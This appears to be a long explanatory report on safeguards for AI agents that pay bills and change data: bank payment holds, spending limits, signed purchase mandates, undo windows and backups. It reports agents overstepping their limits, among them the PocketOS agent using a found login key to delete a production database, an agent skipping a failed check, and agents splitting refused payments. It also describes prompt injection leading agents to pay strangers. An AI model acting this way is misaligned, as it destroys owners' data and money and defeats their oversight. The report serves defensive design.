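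Bankers disagreed about the delay in Business Standard's *Banks okay with RBI's payment delay proposal, seek easing of ₹10,000 cap*. One senior banker described a concern that the fight against fraud would inconvenience everyone, and said that some thought the threshold was too low. Another thought the delay was a good idea and said that banks could find the right threshold only by trying one. An industry source worried that scams would move to merchant payments, which the delay didn't cover.

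RBI then dropped the hour's delay from the November draft. Panda reports the omission without giving a reason. The bankers' objections may have contributed, since a deputy governor had called the proposal an "idea" and said RBI would accept negative feedback. But RBI kept the trusted-person mechanism, which can also delay a payment by up to an hour, so opposition to any delay doesn't fully explain the decision. RBI may have treated that mechanism differently because it is voluntary.

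The draft still uses waiting periods for changes to an account. When a customer activates a digital payment channel, the bank must cap total transfers through it for the first 24 hours, and the customer can't change the cap during that time. This could slow a thief or a hijacked agent that activates a new channel, but it wouldn't affect an agent using one the owner activated more than 24 hours earlier.

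### Delaying only suspicious payments

In the United Kingdom, banks may delay a payment only when they have grounds to suspect fraud. India may be moving in a similar direction. According to the Business Standard editorial *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026), its Supreme Court has pressed banks to spot and temporarily suspend transfers that don't fit a customer's past behaviour.

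The UK power came into force on 30 October 2024 and is now in regulation 86 of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017). A bank must normally get a payment to the recipient's bank by the end of the next business day. If by then it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, it may delay the payment to contact the payer or another relevant party. It must tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything the payer needs to do. The delay can last until the end of the fourth business day after the bank received the order, so an order received on a Thursday could wait until the following Wednesday.

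The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, warns in *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) that an unusual payment isn't necessarily suspicious. A bank that delays a payment must release it as soon as its doubts are resolved, even if the time allowed for the delay hasn't run out. If it still has doubts when the time runs out, it must pay or refuse under its ordinary terms, because the delay gives it no extra right to refuse. The FCA also says banks will probably need staff who can answer customers' questions in real time.

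A conversation during a delay can do more than the delay alone. Banks told Frontier Economics that specialist teams often had to speak to customers directly to interrupt a scam, which they called "breaking the spell". A criminal who can keep a victim on the phone for an hour can defeat a one-hour hold, but this is harder if the bank's fraud team is also talking to the victim.

The bank's power to delay a payment fits some of an agent's failures much better than others. If an attacker's hidden instructions lead an agent to pay a stranger, the bank might suspect an outsider of dishonesty, as the power requires. If the agent pays the wrong supplier by mistake, nobody has been dishonest, so the bank can't use the power however odd the payment looks. The owner would need their own hold for such mistakes.

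An agent can also pay a bill twice if it mistakes a bank's delay for a failed payment. Some respondents to the FCA worried about payments that customers start through a third-party app, because the app may not learn that the bank has paused the payment. The FCA didn't require banks to tell the app. An agent using such an app might pay the same bill again by card, and the bank might then release the original payment two days later. Before trying again, the agent should check with the bank whether the first payment is still pending.

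The burden on customers depends on how many payments banks stop. *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), a review of the Treasury's forecasts by the UK's Regulatory Policy Committee, puts the number of payments raising a possible fraud alert at 2.7 million to 16.4 million, or 0.04% to 0.24% of the total. An earlier version gave 16 million to 27 million because of a spreadsheet error. Even the top of the corrected range is about one payment in 400, so most people would rarely notice the policy.

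A delay may hurt small businesses more than large ones, as RPC notes. The bank must cover interest and charges that result directly from the delay, including a third party's late-payment fee, but not wider losses. A freelancer who loses a job because a deposit arrived late would bear that loss. Larger businesses can agree with their bank to opt out of the power, but consumers, charities and micro-enterprises (the smallest firms) can't. Most one-person businesses will therefore keep the protection and face occasional delays.

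### Did the delays reduce fraud?

Frontier Economics found that the value of authorised push payment scams on the UK's main instant payment system was about 21% (£73 million) lower in the year after October 2024 than in 2023. This fall doesn't isolate the effect of payment delays, because rules requiring banks to reimburse most victims came into force on 7 October, three weeks before the power to delay payments. The largest falls came at firms that had had the highest fraud rates, which suggests that the reimbursement rules were an important cause. Frontier Economics' presentation of the findings listed the delay law as outside the scope of the study.

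One firm in the study introduced holds for higher-risk payments, and its fraud losses were about half what it had forecast. But it also introduced new detection models, better warnings and checks on incoming money, and the comparison relies on the firm's own forecast. The holds may therefore have been very useful or added almost nothing.

Before the power began, the Treasury forecast a net benefit of £87.7 million. Nearly all of that would go to banks and other payment firms, which would have fewer victims to reimburse. The RPC rated the plan for measuring the results as weak. The FCA has since told firms to record how long they delay each payment and whether they eventually complete or refuse it. Those records could show how often a delay ends without a payment. To estimate the fraud prevented, researchers would also need to know how many of the stopped payments were genuine and how many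 victims paid by another route.

There is somewhat better evidence on the downsides of targeted checks. Frontier Economics found more friction for some payments but little sign of wider harm to consumers or businesses, and use of the instant payment system kept growing. This offers some reassurance about stopping a small, risky share of payments, but much less about delaying every transfer above ₹10,000.

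According to RBI, banks in Singapore must impose restrictions for at least 12 hours after a customer takes a high-risk step, such as activating digital banking on a new device or resetting important login details. During that time the bank may suspend or limit outgoing payments. This delay is well suited to stopping a thief who has stolen a password and is setting up their own phone. An agent that already works on the owner's laptop has no new device to activate, so a bad payment from it may never trigger the delay.

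### Delays in software and cryptocurrency

A delay can help without the user's attention if other people are looking for the problem. Programmers rely on this when they install packages, which are software that others have published for reuse. An attacker who takes over a popular package can publish a malicious version, and a coding agent might install it minutes later. Some installation tools let the user block versions published too recently, such as within the last seven days. If researchers or other users discover the attack on the second day and the package's host removes the malicious version before the seven days are up, the agent never installs it.

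Having the agent install only software versions that are at least a week old takes a lone user unusually little effort, because strangers check new releases in the meantime and a week-old version is usually good enough. The main drawback is that security fixes also arrive late, so the user needs an exception for urgent ones. The delay also doesn't stop an attack that stays hidden for a month. The age limit has to be in a settings file the agent can't edit.

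Bank holds could benefit from strangers' reports in the same way. If a criminal uses one account to collect from several victims, the first victim's report might reach the banks while a second victim's payment is still waiting. RBI listed this extra time for detection among the advantages of its proposal. No such report would reveal an agent's own mistake, because no stranger knows that Asha meant to pay a different supplier.

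Some cryptocurrency wallets use a timelock, a rule that makes a withdrawal wait for a fixed period. In a typical design, the owner or the agent requests a withdrawal, and the funds can't move for, say, 48 hours. During that time, the owner can cancel the withdrawal with a separate key. Cryptocurrency payments usually can't be reversed, so the delay may be the owner's only chance to stop a theft.

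A delay helps only if the wallet's own rules enforce it. If an app on the laptop enforces it instead and the agent can read the wallet's key, the agent can send the money without using the app. The owner also needs an alert from a service that watches the wallet, because no bank will call about a suspicious withdrawal. If the cancellation key is on the same laptop, a hijacked agent could use it to cancel the owner's attempt to move the money to safety.

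### Which payments should wait?

A small business can hold some payments and let the rest through. Suppose a web designer's agent makes 600 genuine payments a year, including 24 above £250 to new payees. It also makes three bad ones: £2,400 to a new payee on a forged invoice, £600 to a regular supplier whose bill the designer has already paid, and £40 to a new payee for a subscription nobody wanted. The designer's bank can hold every payment for 24 hours, or only payments above £250 to new payees. The catch rates in the last row are guesses, based on the assumption that people read 25 notices of held payments a year more carefully than 603.

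| | Hold on every payment | Hold on new payees above £250 |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine payments delayed | 600 | 24 |
| Total delay to genuine payments | 14,400 hours | 576 hours |
| Harm the designer could prevent | £3,040 | £2,400 |
| Harm prevented at the guessed catch rates | £912 (30% caught) | £1,920 (80% caught) |

The narrower hold covers 79% of the possible harm with 4% of the delay that holding all payments would cause. Extending it to all payments would cover another £640 of possible harm but add 13,824 hours of delay, which is less than 5p of harm covered per added hour. If the guesses about attention are roughly right, holding all payments would prevent less harm than the narrower hold, because the designer would stop reading the notices.

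The result depends on the invented payments. If most of the losses came from duplicate bills to regular suppliers, the narrow rule would miss them. An hour of delay often does no harm. An invoice due in two weeks can wait a day if the agent submits the payment early, so the designer could apply a wider hold to routine bills than to deposits that secure a booking.

The bank should also treat a regular supplier as a new payee if its account number changes, since a forged invoice often works by changing the account number. A payee should stay new for more than one payment. Otherwise an attacker could have the agent send £5 on Monday and then £2,400 on Tuesday without a delay.

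### Urgent payments and growing whitelists

Sometimes a delay does damage. A courier may refuse to release a parcel until the customs charge arrives, or a landlord may give the room to someone who pays today. If people can't make exceptions in such cases, they will probably turn the delay off altogether.

The designer should therefore be able to release one named payment early, from a phone the agent can't use. An agent that can override its own hold may well do so, like the one at Anthropic that skipped a failed check. Early release turns the hold back into an approval prompt for that payment, with the same risk that the designer hurries and approves it without checking it properly.

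A fraudster will also ask for the money to be released early. A caller who says the money must move now can usually explain why the delay doesn't apply. For large payments to new accounts, the bank could require a phone call before releasing the money early and ask whether anyone has told the customer to skip the wait. This would irritate a customer with a genuine emergency, but the call might take five minutes, while the full hold would take a day.

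Whitelists weaken a hold more gradually. If the designer adds two payees a month, the list has 48 names after two years, and perhaps only a handful of payments a year are still delayed. This is mostly sensible, since the designer knows those suppliers by then. But under RBI's proposal, a payment to a whitelisted payee would have skipped the hold whatever its size. If an agent had added a zero to a regular bill of ₹12,000, it would have sent ₹120,000 immediately.

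A better entry would name one account number and a maximum amount, such as one and a half times the largest bill so far. It would lapse if the designer hadn't paid that account for six months. Additions to the list should wait 24 hours and trigger a message to the designer's phone, because adding a payee and then paying them is the obvious way to avoid the hold. The agent can suggest payees, but only the designer should be able to add them.

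## How should limits on an agent's transactions be set?

A hold protects the owner only if they read the notice in time, but a spending limit works even while they are asleep, because the bank refuses any payment above it. It works the same way whether the agent misread an invoice, followed an attacker's instructions or did what a deceived owner asked. But a limit checks only the amount, not whether the payment is right. With a £100 limit, the bank will send £90 to a fraudster and refuse to send £110 to a genuine supplier. A limit therefore replaces almost none of a second approver's judgement, though it can keep losses to a sum the owner can afford.

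### What each kind of limit misses

| Limit | Example | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Per transaction | £250 a payment | A large sum split into smaller payments |
| Per payee | £300 a day to each supplier | Payments to many different payees |
| Per day | £300 in total | A smaller loss repeated every day |
| By merchant type | Only travel and office supplies | The wrong purchase from a permitted type of shop |
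| By time of day | No payments from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | Anything the agent does in the daytime |
| By count | 20 emails a day | One very harmful email |

A per-transaction limit is the easiest to defeat because it doesn't restrict the number of payments, and so doesn't cap the total loss. Suppose the web designer's bank refuses payments above £250, and the agent accepts a forged invoice for £2,400. The agent can pay it as ten payments of £240 within a few minutes. Even an agent that hasn't been hijacked might do this, since splitting a refused payment is an obvious way to finish the job. If the bank also set a daily limit of £300, paying the £2,400 would take eight days.

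Per-payee limits have a similar gap. If the limit is £300 a day for each payee, an agent with ten payees can spend £3,000 a day. When a customer adds a payee to an agent's spending rule, Dakota, a payments company, requires a cap on the total amount or number of payments. Swapping one payee for another counts as adding one, because the new payee starts with an unspent budget.

Limits by merchant type need a daily total as well as a cap on each transaction. *UPI to allow insurance, capital markets transactions*, by Kumar (2025), lists the ceilings that India's instant payment system sets by payment type. Insurance premiums and one category of business payments both have a ceiling of ₹500,000 per transaction, but only insurance has a daily ceiling, which is ₹1 million. Merchant type also reveals little about what the agent is buying. A card that works only in supermarkets can still buy gift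 cards, which are nearly as useful to a thief as cash.

### The most an agent can lose unnoticed

A daily limit lets the owner work out the worst case in advance. If the limit is C and the owner learns of the problem D days after the first bad payment, the loss by then is at most C × D, however many payments or payees are involved. With a limit of £300, an owner who checks the account every three days can lose £900, and one who reads only a monthly statement can lose about £9,000.

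This bound depends on several conditions:

- The limit must cover every way the agent can pay. Separate £300 limits on a bank account, a card and an online wallet make C £900.
- The agent must be unable to raise the limit.
- D must count every period in which the agent gets a fresh allowance. If the limit resets at midnight, an agent can spend £300 at 11:50 p.m. and another £300 at 12:10 a.m. A limit on any rolling 24 hours prevents this.
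- The owner must be able to stop payments on noticing the problem. Each extra day spent trying to reach the bank can cost another £300.

Halving the time it takes to notice a bad transaction reduces the maximum possible loss as much as halving the limit does, and it doesn't block any purchases. Prompt alerts and regular account reviews are therefore often a less disruptive way to reduce the possible loss.

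A fixed total limits an agent's spending however long it goes unchecked. If the owner puts £200 on a prepaid card and turns off automatic top-ups, the agent can spend no more than £200, even if nobody looks at the card for a year. Automatic top-ups remove that limit because the card refills as the agent spends.

### Harm without a price

Emails, deletions and changes to records need limits on their number, because spending limits only cover payments. A spending limit wouldn't have stopped the command that deleted PocketOS's database, for example. If an owner takes three days to notice a problem, an agent limited to 20 emails a day can send at most 60 in that time.

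Limiting the number of actions doesn't limit how much harm each one does. One email can send a client's files to a competitor, and one message to a mailing list can reach 5,000 customers. The PocketOS agent did its damage with a single command. It therefore makes more sense to count email recipients and the records a command would delete than to count emails and commands. The service that carries out the action must be the one that enforces the limit. A limit inside PocketOS's database software might not have stopped the agent, because it sent its command to the cloud provider.

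For some actions, even one mistake would do more harm than the owner could accept. The limit for those should be zero, which in practice means giving the agent a login that can't perform them.

### Where to enforce a limit

Written instructions don't bind an agent, so something outside it has to refuse the payment.

A bank's limit on an account can cover all money leaving it, including payments the owner makes personally. To keep their own payments unrestricted, the owner can open a second account for the agent and keep little money in it. A virtual card, which is a card number created for a particular use, can have its own limit if the issuer offers one. Either arrangement fails if the owner's main card number is saved in the browser the agent uses.

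Cryptocurrency wallets can enforce limits too. Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues explain in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* that developers can write spending limits into the payment code and restrict how fast transactions follow one another. These limits matter more than they would on a card. The law firm FBT Gibbons notes that x402, a system from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets agents pay automatically, settles instantly and gives customers no way to reverse a charge.

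A newer option is a payment credential issued specifically for the agent, which carries limits that the payment companies check.

### Signed purchase mandates

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by agents. Version 0.2, described in the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the seller, while a payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Either can be "open", containing the user's conditions for a future purchase, or "closed", covering one final purchase.

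The documentation includes an example in which a user wants one particular pair of trainers from one shop for no more than $200. If the user won't be there when the agent buys them, the purchase works like this:

1. The agent drafts open mandates containing the item, the shop, the maximum price and an expiry time one hour away.
2. A screen that no language model controls shows these conditions to the user, who approves them, for instance with a fingerprint. The signed mandates include the agent's public key, so other agents can't use them.
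3. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs the final order for $199.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that order and attaches the open ones.
5. The company that supplies the payment credential checks the seller and the amount against the user's conditions. If they match, it issues a token for the payment.
6. The shop checks the goods against the user's conditions, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order.

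Ordinary deterministic code, not a language model, must do all of this checking. The item list also catches errors that a money limit can't, such as the agent buying the wrong trainers for $150 under a $200 limit. The list is hard to write for a request like "find my sister a present", but a seller that is unsure what the user wants can require the user to come back and confirm.

The conditions can also cover repeated purchases. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lets the user set a schedule, a maximum number of payments, a date range and a total budget. Suppose a user allows monthly payments of up to $100 each, with a total budget of $1,000. If the agent buys the wrong thing and the user notices after 45 days, the agent will have made at most two payments, totaling no more than $200. Even if the user never notices, the agent can spend no more than $1,000.

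Whoever checks the mandate has to keep a running total to enforce the budget. The limit on each payment needs no such record, but on its own it can be evaded by splitting a large payment into smaller ones. AP2 prohibits an agent from using an open mandate for several different orders, but that rule applies to the agent, and a hijacked agent might break it. The payment company should therefore keep its own list of the mandates it has already accepted.

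AP2's documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the limit on each payment in cents, but one example gives the maximum as 100.50 with US dollars as the currency. A developer who used the wrong unit could set a limit a hundred times too high or too low.

In one version of the scheme, the user signs with their own key. In the other, the agent's provider signs after the user approves, so the payment companies have to trust that the provider showed the user the conditions properly. The agent drafts the conditions in both versions, and a user who doesn't read them may approve a limit of $2,000 instead of $200.

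Few people can rely on AP2 yet. Its developers have handed further work on the standard to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure logins. In July 2026 Lumar rated AP2's adoption as "early pilots" and listed no outside company verified to be using it in a live service.

### Card networks' credentials for agents

Visa gives an agent a token that replaces the customer's card number, and the customer approves an instruction describing the purchase. Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) gives examples such as school supplies for under $100 and a flight from Austin to Chicago for no more than $350. The agent's software submits the instruction with fields that include a "decline threshold", its currency and an expiry time. In PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*, a Visa executive says the company loads the instruction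 into its network and sends the payment to the customer's bank only if it matches the instruction.

The customer normally has to set up a passkey, a login tied to their own device, before the agent can create an instruction. Visa tells developers not to proceed if that step fails, unless Visa has approved an exception. This should make it harder for an agent to raise its own limit.

Mastercard's equivalent is Verifiable Intent, an open-source specification designed to work with other payment networks too. According to agent-intent, the project that publishes the code, it links the card provider, the user and the agent in a chain of signed credentials that carry the user's limits, such as a range of permitted amounts. FBT Gibbons found that, as of April 2026, Visa's public rules explicitly covered payments by agents, while Mastercard's did not mention them.

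OpenAI and the payments company Stripe use a token that, according to FBT Gibbons, works only for one seller and one basket total, so a thief could do little with it. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describes spending controls for agents that are still under development for the company's app.

### Customer-set limits in India

The Reserve Bank of India's November 2026 draft would require banks to offer many of these limits on ordinary accounts. According to Panda, customers could limit the size of each transaction and the daily total for each payee, each payment channel and all digital channels combined. They could also choose hours when a channel stays off. These limits could only be stricter than the bank's own. Mint's *RBI proposes digital payment safeguards* gives the example of a customer whose bank allows UPI payments of up to ₹100,000, who could choose a limit of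 ₹20,000 but not ₹150,000.

The total across all channels is the most useful limit for someone with an agent. Without it, an agent that reached its limit on UPI could keep making payments through internet banking. A limit on the total could also stop an agent from splitting transfers to stay under the trusted-person threshold. If the daily total were ₹50,000, the bank would refuse the second of two ₹40,000 payments, but Asha would have to raise the limit to pay a genuine invoice for ₹80,000. Cards have separate controls in the draft, so she should set those too.

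Free Press Journal's *RBI Eyes ‘Stop Switch’ For Bank Accounts* reports that new customers' digital channels would start switched off. New cards would work at cash machines and shop terminals in India, but most would not work online until the customer turned on online payments.

The draft's "stop switch" is meant to shorten the time between noticing a problem and ending it. It would block all new payments, whether started by the customer or by an agent using the customer's login. It would also block new standing instructions and prevent anyone from registering the account with another UPI app. Customers could use the switch by phone or at a cash machine as well as online, which helps if the agent has control of their computer. Banks in Singapore and some in Australia already offer something similar.

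However, the switch does not stop existing recurring payments. If an agent signed Asha up for an unwanted monthly service last week, she would have to cancel it separately. Loan instalments and bank charges also continue, but payments to her suppliers stop until she proves her identity and turns the switch off.

In its April paper, RBI warned that these controls may not work if a fraudster gains temporary access to the customer's device. An agent that operates the owner's computer has that access all day. If it can log in to the bank and read the confirmation codes, it can raise the limit before it pays. The draft requires banks to tell customers immediately when anyone changes a limit, but Asha would be safer changing limits only from a phone the agent can't reach.

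### Choosing the amount

RBI says the card controls it has required since 2020 have reduced fraud, but it gives no figures on how many customers use them, what limits they choose or how often those limits block purchases they want. Other evidence about people's choices is indirect. Yan's participants chose "ask" for most of the rules they wrote in advance, which suggests people find it hard to commit to a firm rule. Half of Claude Code's command-line users had added a rule of their own to loosen its permission prompts, though the permissions programmers set may be a poor guide to the limits people would choose for bank transactions. Choice Escrow, the company that declined dual control, also declined daily limits.

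A default can protect people who never choose a limit, but the Indian default would do little for people with agents. The owner must switch on a payment channel before an agent can pay suppliers. A special ceiling applies for the first 24 hours. After that, the agent can spend up to the bank's limit unless the owner sets a lower one.

The owner's records are probably the best guide for setting limits. Suppose the web designer made payments on 250 days last year, and the daily total was above £100 on 50 of those days, £300 on 12 and £1,000 on 2.

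| Daily limit | Days a year with a refused payment | Most the agent can lose in 3 days | Most it can lose in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 50 | £300 | £3,000 |
| £300 | 12 | £900 | £9,000 |
| £1,000 | 2 | £3,000 | £30,000 |

Lowering the limit from £1,000 to £300 adds ten days of refused payments a year and reduces the most that could be lost in three days by £2,100, or £210 for each extra day of refusals. Lowering it again to £100 adds 38 more days and reduces the possible loss by only £600, or about £16 for each extra day. For this designer, £300 looks like a sensible choice. Keeping the £1,000 limit and checking the account every day would be about as good, since the possible loss would be £1,000 rather than £900.

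Some blocked purchases will end up costing more. If the limit stops an agent from buying the last two train tickets at a low fare, the tickets may be gone by the time the designer raises it. A limit set too close to the advertised price can also block a purchase when the shop adds delivery. In AP2's example, a $5 delivery charge would take the $199 trainers over the $200 maximum.

Refusals also tempt the owner to raise the limit permanently. If the designer raises it to £1,200 to buy a laptop and forgets to lower it, the worst-case loss quadruples. A temporary exception for one payee and one amount avoids this but adds an approval prompt. Banks could also make customers wait a day for a permanent increase but apply reductions immediately.

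Large, predictable bills don't need to go through the agent. The designer can pay rent by standing order and the annual insurance premium personally, so the agent's limit can stay low. The designer still has to add new suppliers, remove old ones and adjust the amounts when prices rise. This might take a few minutes a month with one account and one card, but someone who has given an agent access to six services has six sets of limits to maintain.

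## Which actions can be made reversible, and for how long?

Undo lets an owner give an agent some permissions that the owner would otherwise have to withhold. For example, an owner can let an agent delete files if every deleted file can be recovered. Undo also corrects the owner's own mistakes. But unlike a second approver, it doesn't stop a bad action from taking effect. Someone must notice the damage while the old state still exists, and some actions can't be undone.

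### What an owner can get back

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the user can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A saved version of a private file meets all three. An activity log may fail the second, because it can record an old setting without giving the user a way to restore it.

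Other actions allow only compensation, a further action that leads to an acceptable result with some loss. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) give the examples of sending a correction after a mistaken email and cancelling a ticket for a fee. They count a settled payment and the deletion of a file's only copy as irreversible. They argue that a more capable agent can't reduce these losses after the event, but that a service can reduce them by adding a way to cancel.

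Disclosure is also irreversible, though the owner can sometimes limit the harm. Changing a leaked password makes the old one useless, but no similar step can protect a client's medical details after an agent leaks them.

Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that let agents use services such as code hosting, web browsing and payments. Of these, 333 change nothing, and the other 203 fall into four classes.

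| Class | Example | What the owner can get back | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restorable | Editing a private file that has a saved earlier version | The exact earlier state | 31 (15%) |
| Compensable | Booking a ticket that has a cancellation fee | An acceptable result at a known cost | 18 (9%) |
| Hard to recover | Changing who has access to an account | Perhaps everything, but only with outside help or open-ended effort | 39 (19%) |
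| Irreversible | Sending a client's file to a stranger | Nothing that removes the harm | 115 (57%) |

These are draft labels, written with AI assistance, and the 15% may be too high. Sufi later rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and put 67 of them in a less recoverable class than the draft had. The 148 included all 31 tools that the draft had labeled restorable, but Sufi rated only two tools as restorable.

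Agents rarely use irreversible tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that only 0.8% of 998,481 sampled actions appeared irreversible (emailing a customer, for example). A model classified the actions, and the sample overweights agents that take many small steps, such as coding agents. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would take about four irreversible ones, which its owner could check far more carefully than all 500.

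An action's name doesn't show whether it can be reversed. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab with unsaved text and then reopened it, Firefox and Chromium (the software behind Chrome) restored text from a plain text box, but Safari didn't. None of the three restored unsaved text from an editor with formatting.

### Keeping the old state

Version history keeps earlier copies of a file, so the owner can undo a change by restoring an old copy. Programmers mostly use Git, which can restore only work that someone has "committed", or recorded as a version, so a freelancer should commit everything before the agent starts.

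A snapshot records a whole folder or disk at one moment. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a system that takes snapshots throughout an agent's work:

1. Before each decision by the agent's model, the system records the agent's conversation and any changes to its working folder.
2. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks an earlier point and writes a note about what it has learned.
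3. The system reverses later edits, restores deleted files and removes new ones.
4. It also returns the conversation to that point and adds the note, so that the agent can try something else.

Two OpenAI models completed more of a set of 82 engineering tasks when they could rewind the working folder to an earlier snapshot than when they carried on from the damaged state, started again or had each action checked for safety. Rewinding restores only that folder, so it can't undo anything the agent did to an outside service. The agent also decides when to rewind and may not notice that it has deleted the wrong file, so the owner needs a separate way to restore a snapshot.

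Soft deletion marks data as deleted and hides it, but removes it only after a set time. Until then, the software can restore the data by clearing the mark. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a 30-day trash that users can empty sooner. An agent with permission to empty the trash could destroy the data immediately, so the owner should withhold that permission. Some services offer no trash. Akamai, a cloud company, warns in *Delete a volume* that customers cannot undo the deletion of a volume, a kind of virtual disk.

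The agent can also work on a copy. The software then shows the owner how the copy differs from the original and applies the changes only if the owner agrees. This can prevent a loss even when the agent makes a terrible choice. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026), a customer of the cloud provider Railway thought its built-in agent had erased a database. Railway's support bot replied that the screenshots showed both changes had been discarded and therefore never applied. The protection still depends on someone reading the differences, although one list of proposed changes is easier to read than dozens of separate prompts.

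Backups protect against an agent only if the agent can't delete them. It can delete a nightly copy on the laptop it runs on, or one in a cloud account whose password is saved there. It is safer to have a backup service collect the files using its own login, which the owner never stores on that laptop. The agent can still damage the files, and the service will copy the damage, but the agent can't alter the copies from earlier nights.

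### When undo destroys newer work

If an agent wrongly changes one paragraph of a contract at 10 a.m. and the owner improves another at noon, restoring the 9 a.m. version undoes both changes. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with four versions of a text file, and restoring the whole file erased the later work every time.

A three-way merge did better. It compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, and removes only the agent's changes. This worked in all four tests where the edits were in separate paragraphs. Where both edits affected the same line, the software left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

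Other undo commands failed in similar ways. In Git, after a second person added a commit, the standard undo command removed that commit from the history and left the agent's in place. In a database, undoing the creation of a table also deleted a row that someone had since added. Waghmare and Sufi picked these cases to look for failures, so their results don't show how common such losses are. A shop owner should still save today's orders before restoring last night's database to fix one bad price.

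### The PocketOS deletion

The PocketOS incident involved three of these methods: soft deletion, backups and an old copy. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* is the account of Crane, the company's founder. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent was trying to fix the mismatched credential when it found a login key in an unrelated file. Crane's company had created the key to manage web addresses, without realising that it also allowed deletions. The agent used it to send a deletion command to Railway's programming interface (API), and nine seconds later the volume holding the live database was gone.

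Railway already had a 48-hour undo window for volumes deleted through its website dashboard, but its API deleted them immediately, Abdelwahab explains for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. People usually used the dashboard, whereas software used the API, so the agent's deletion had no undo window.

The founder and the provider describe the backups differently. Crane says that Railway stored them in the same volume as the database and that they were deleted with it. Abdelwahab says that the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway separately keeps "disaster backups" at another site for events such as a data centre failure. On the Saturday, Crane didn't know whether Railway could recover anything. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars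 and emails.

Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, by Monday 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab doesn't say how, but the off-site backups are the most likely source. The agent couldn't reach them, but Crane hadn't known they existed and couldn't restore them without Railway. The deletion therefore belongs in the "hard to recover" class, even though the data came back.

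Railway then gave API deletions the same 48-hour window and delayed the deletion of backups too. It also promised to make the scope of each login key clearer. Crane had also asked for a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner, but Abdelwahab's post doesn't announce one. An owner can now reverse a deletion during the window, but an agent can still start one, and customers may be offline until someone reverses it.

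The gap had already affected at least one other customer. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), someone asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the documented 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) says the company made the change after seeing an agent delete a production database.

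### The undo window and the time to notice

An undo window helps only if it is longer than the time it takes to notice the mistake and restore the data. Suppose a freelancer's recycle bin keeps files for 7 days, and the freelancer checks the business folders on the first of each month. The agent deletes a folder of receipts on 3 March. The bin permanently removes it on 10 March, and the freelancer discovers the loss on 1 April, 22 days too late. If the agent had deleted the folder on 28 March, the freelancer could still have restored it.

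With a 7-day bin and a check every 30 days, the freelancer can recover only data deleted in the 7 days before a check. That is about 23% of deletions if they are equally likely at any time. The table gives the recoverable share for other combinations, assuming the owner recognises every loss at the next check and restores the data at once.

| Undo window | Daily check | Weekly check | Check every 30 days |
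|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 100% | 29% | 7% |
| 7 days | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 30 days | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Two of the 100% figures have no margin. A weekly check with a 7-day bin fails if the freelancer is a day late, and a 30-day bin can fail in a month with 31 days. A 60-day window is better for someone who checks monthly, because it still allows recovery after one late or careless check.

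Railway's 48-hour window would have given PocketOS more than enough time, since Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. But if a web designer's agent deletes a client's volume at 4 p.m. on a Friday, the window closes at 4 p.m. on Sunday, which is too early if the designer doesn't look until Monday morning.

If an agent changes figures in a spreadsheet, the owner will take longer to notice than if a database were missing, because everything appears to be in place. An owner who keeps only the last seven nightly backups will have seven damaged copies a week later. Keeping seven daily, four weekly and twelve monthly copies, 23 in total, reaches back about a year. However, the nearest undamaged copy may be a month older than the damage, and the owner has to redo the work in between.

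Outsiders can shorten the time in which an action is reversible. If an agent shares a private folder through a public link, the owner can withdraw the link, but this prevents disclosure only if nobody has opened it. If the service records who opened the link, the owner can check whether anyone did. Email's "undo send" avoids the problem by delaying the message, so the sender can cancel it before anyone receives it.

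### Effects in other systems

Restoring one system to an earlier date can put it in conflict with another system whose records are newer. When PocketOS restored its database from a three-month-old copy, its newest customers no longer had accounts there, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected the mismatch to take weeks to clean up.

The same happens on a smaller scale whenever an agent's work leaves the owner's computer. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that restoring a local file doesn't withdraw a software release, and recommends describing undo by its consequences instead of by the command. A shop owner would learn much more from "Restores the price list, but not the 14 orders already placed at the wrong price" than from "undo available".

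Software can undo a job that spans several systems by compensating for each step in reverse order. If an agent reserved a van, charged a customer and emailed a confirmation, the software would send a correction, refund the charge and then release the van. If it released the van first, someone else could book it while the customer still held a confirmation. *POLAR* (2026) describes two research systems of this kind. SagaLLM prepares the compensating steps when it plans the job, while STRATUS has a separate undo agent that keeps a list of the actions taken.

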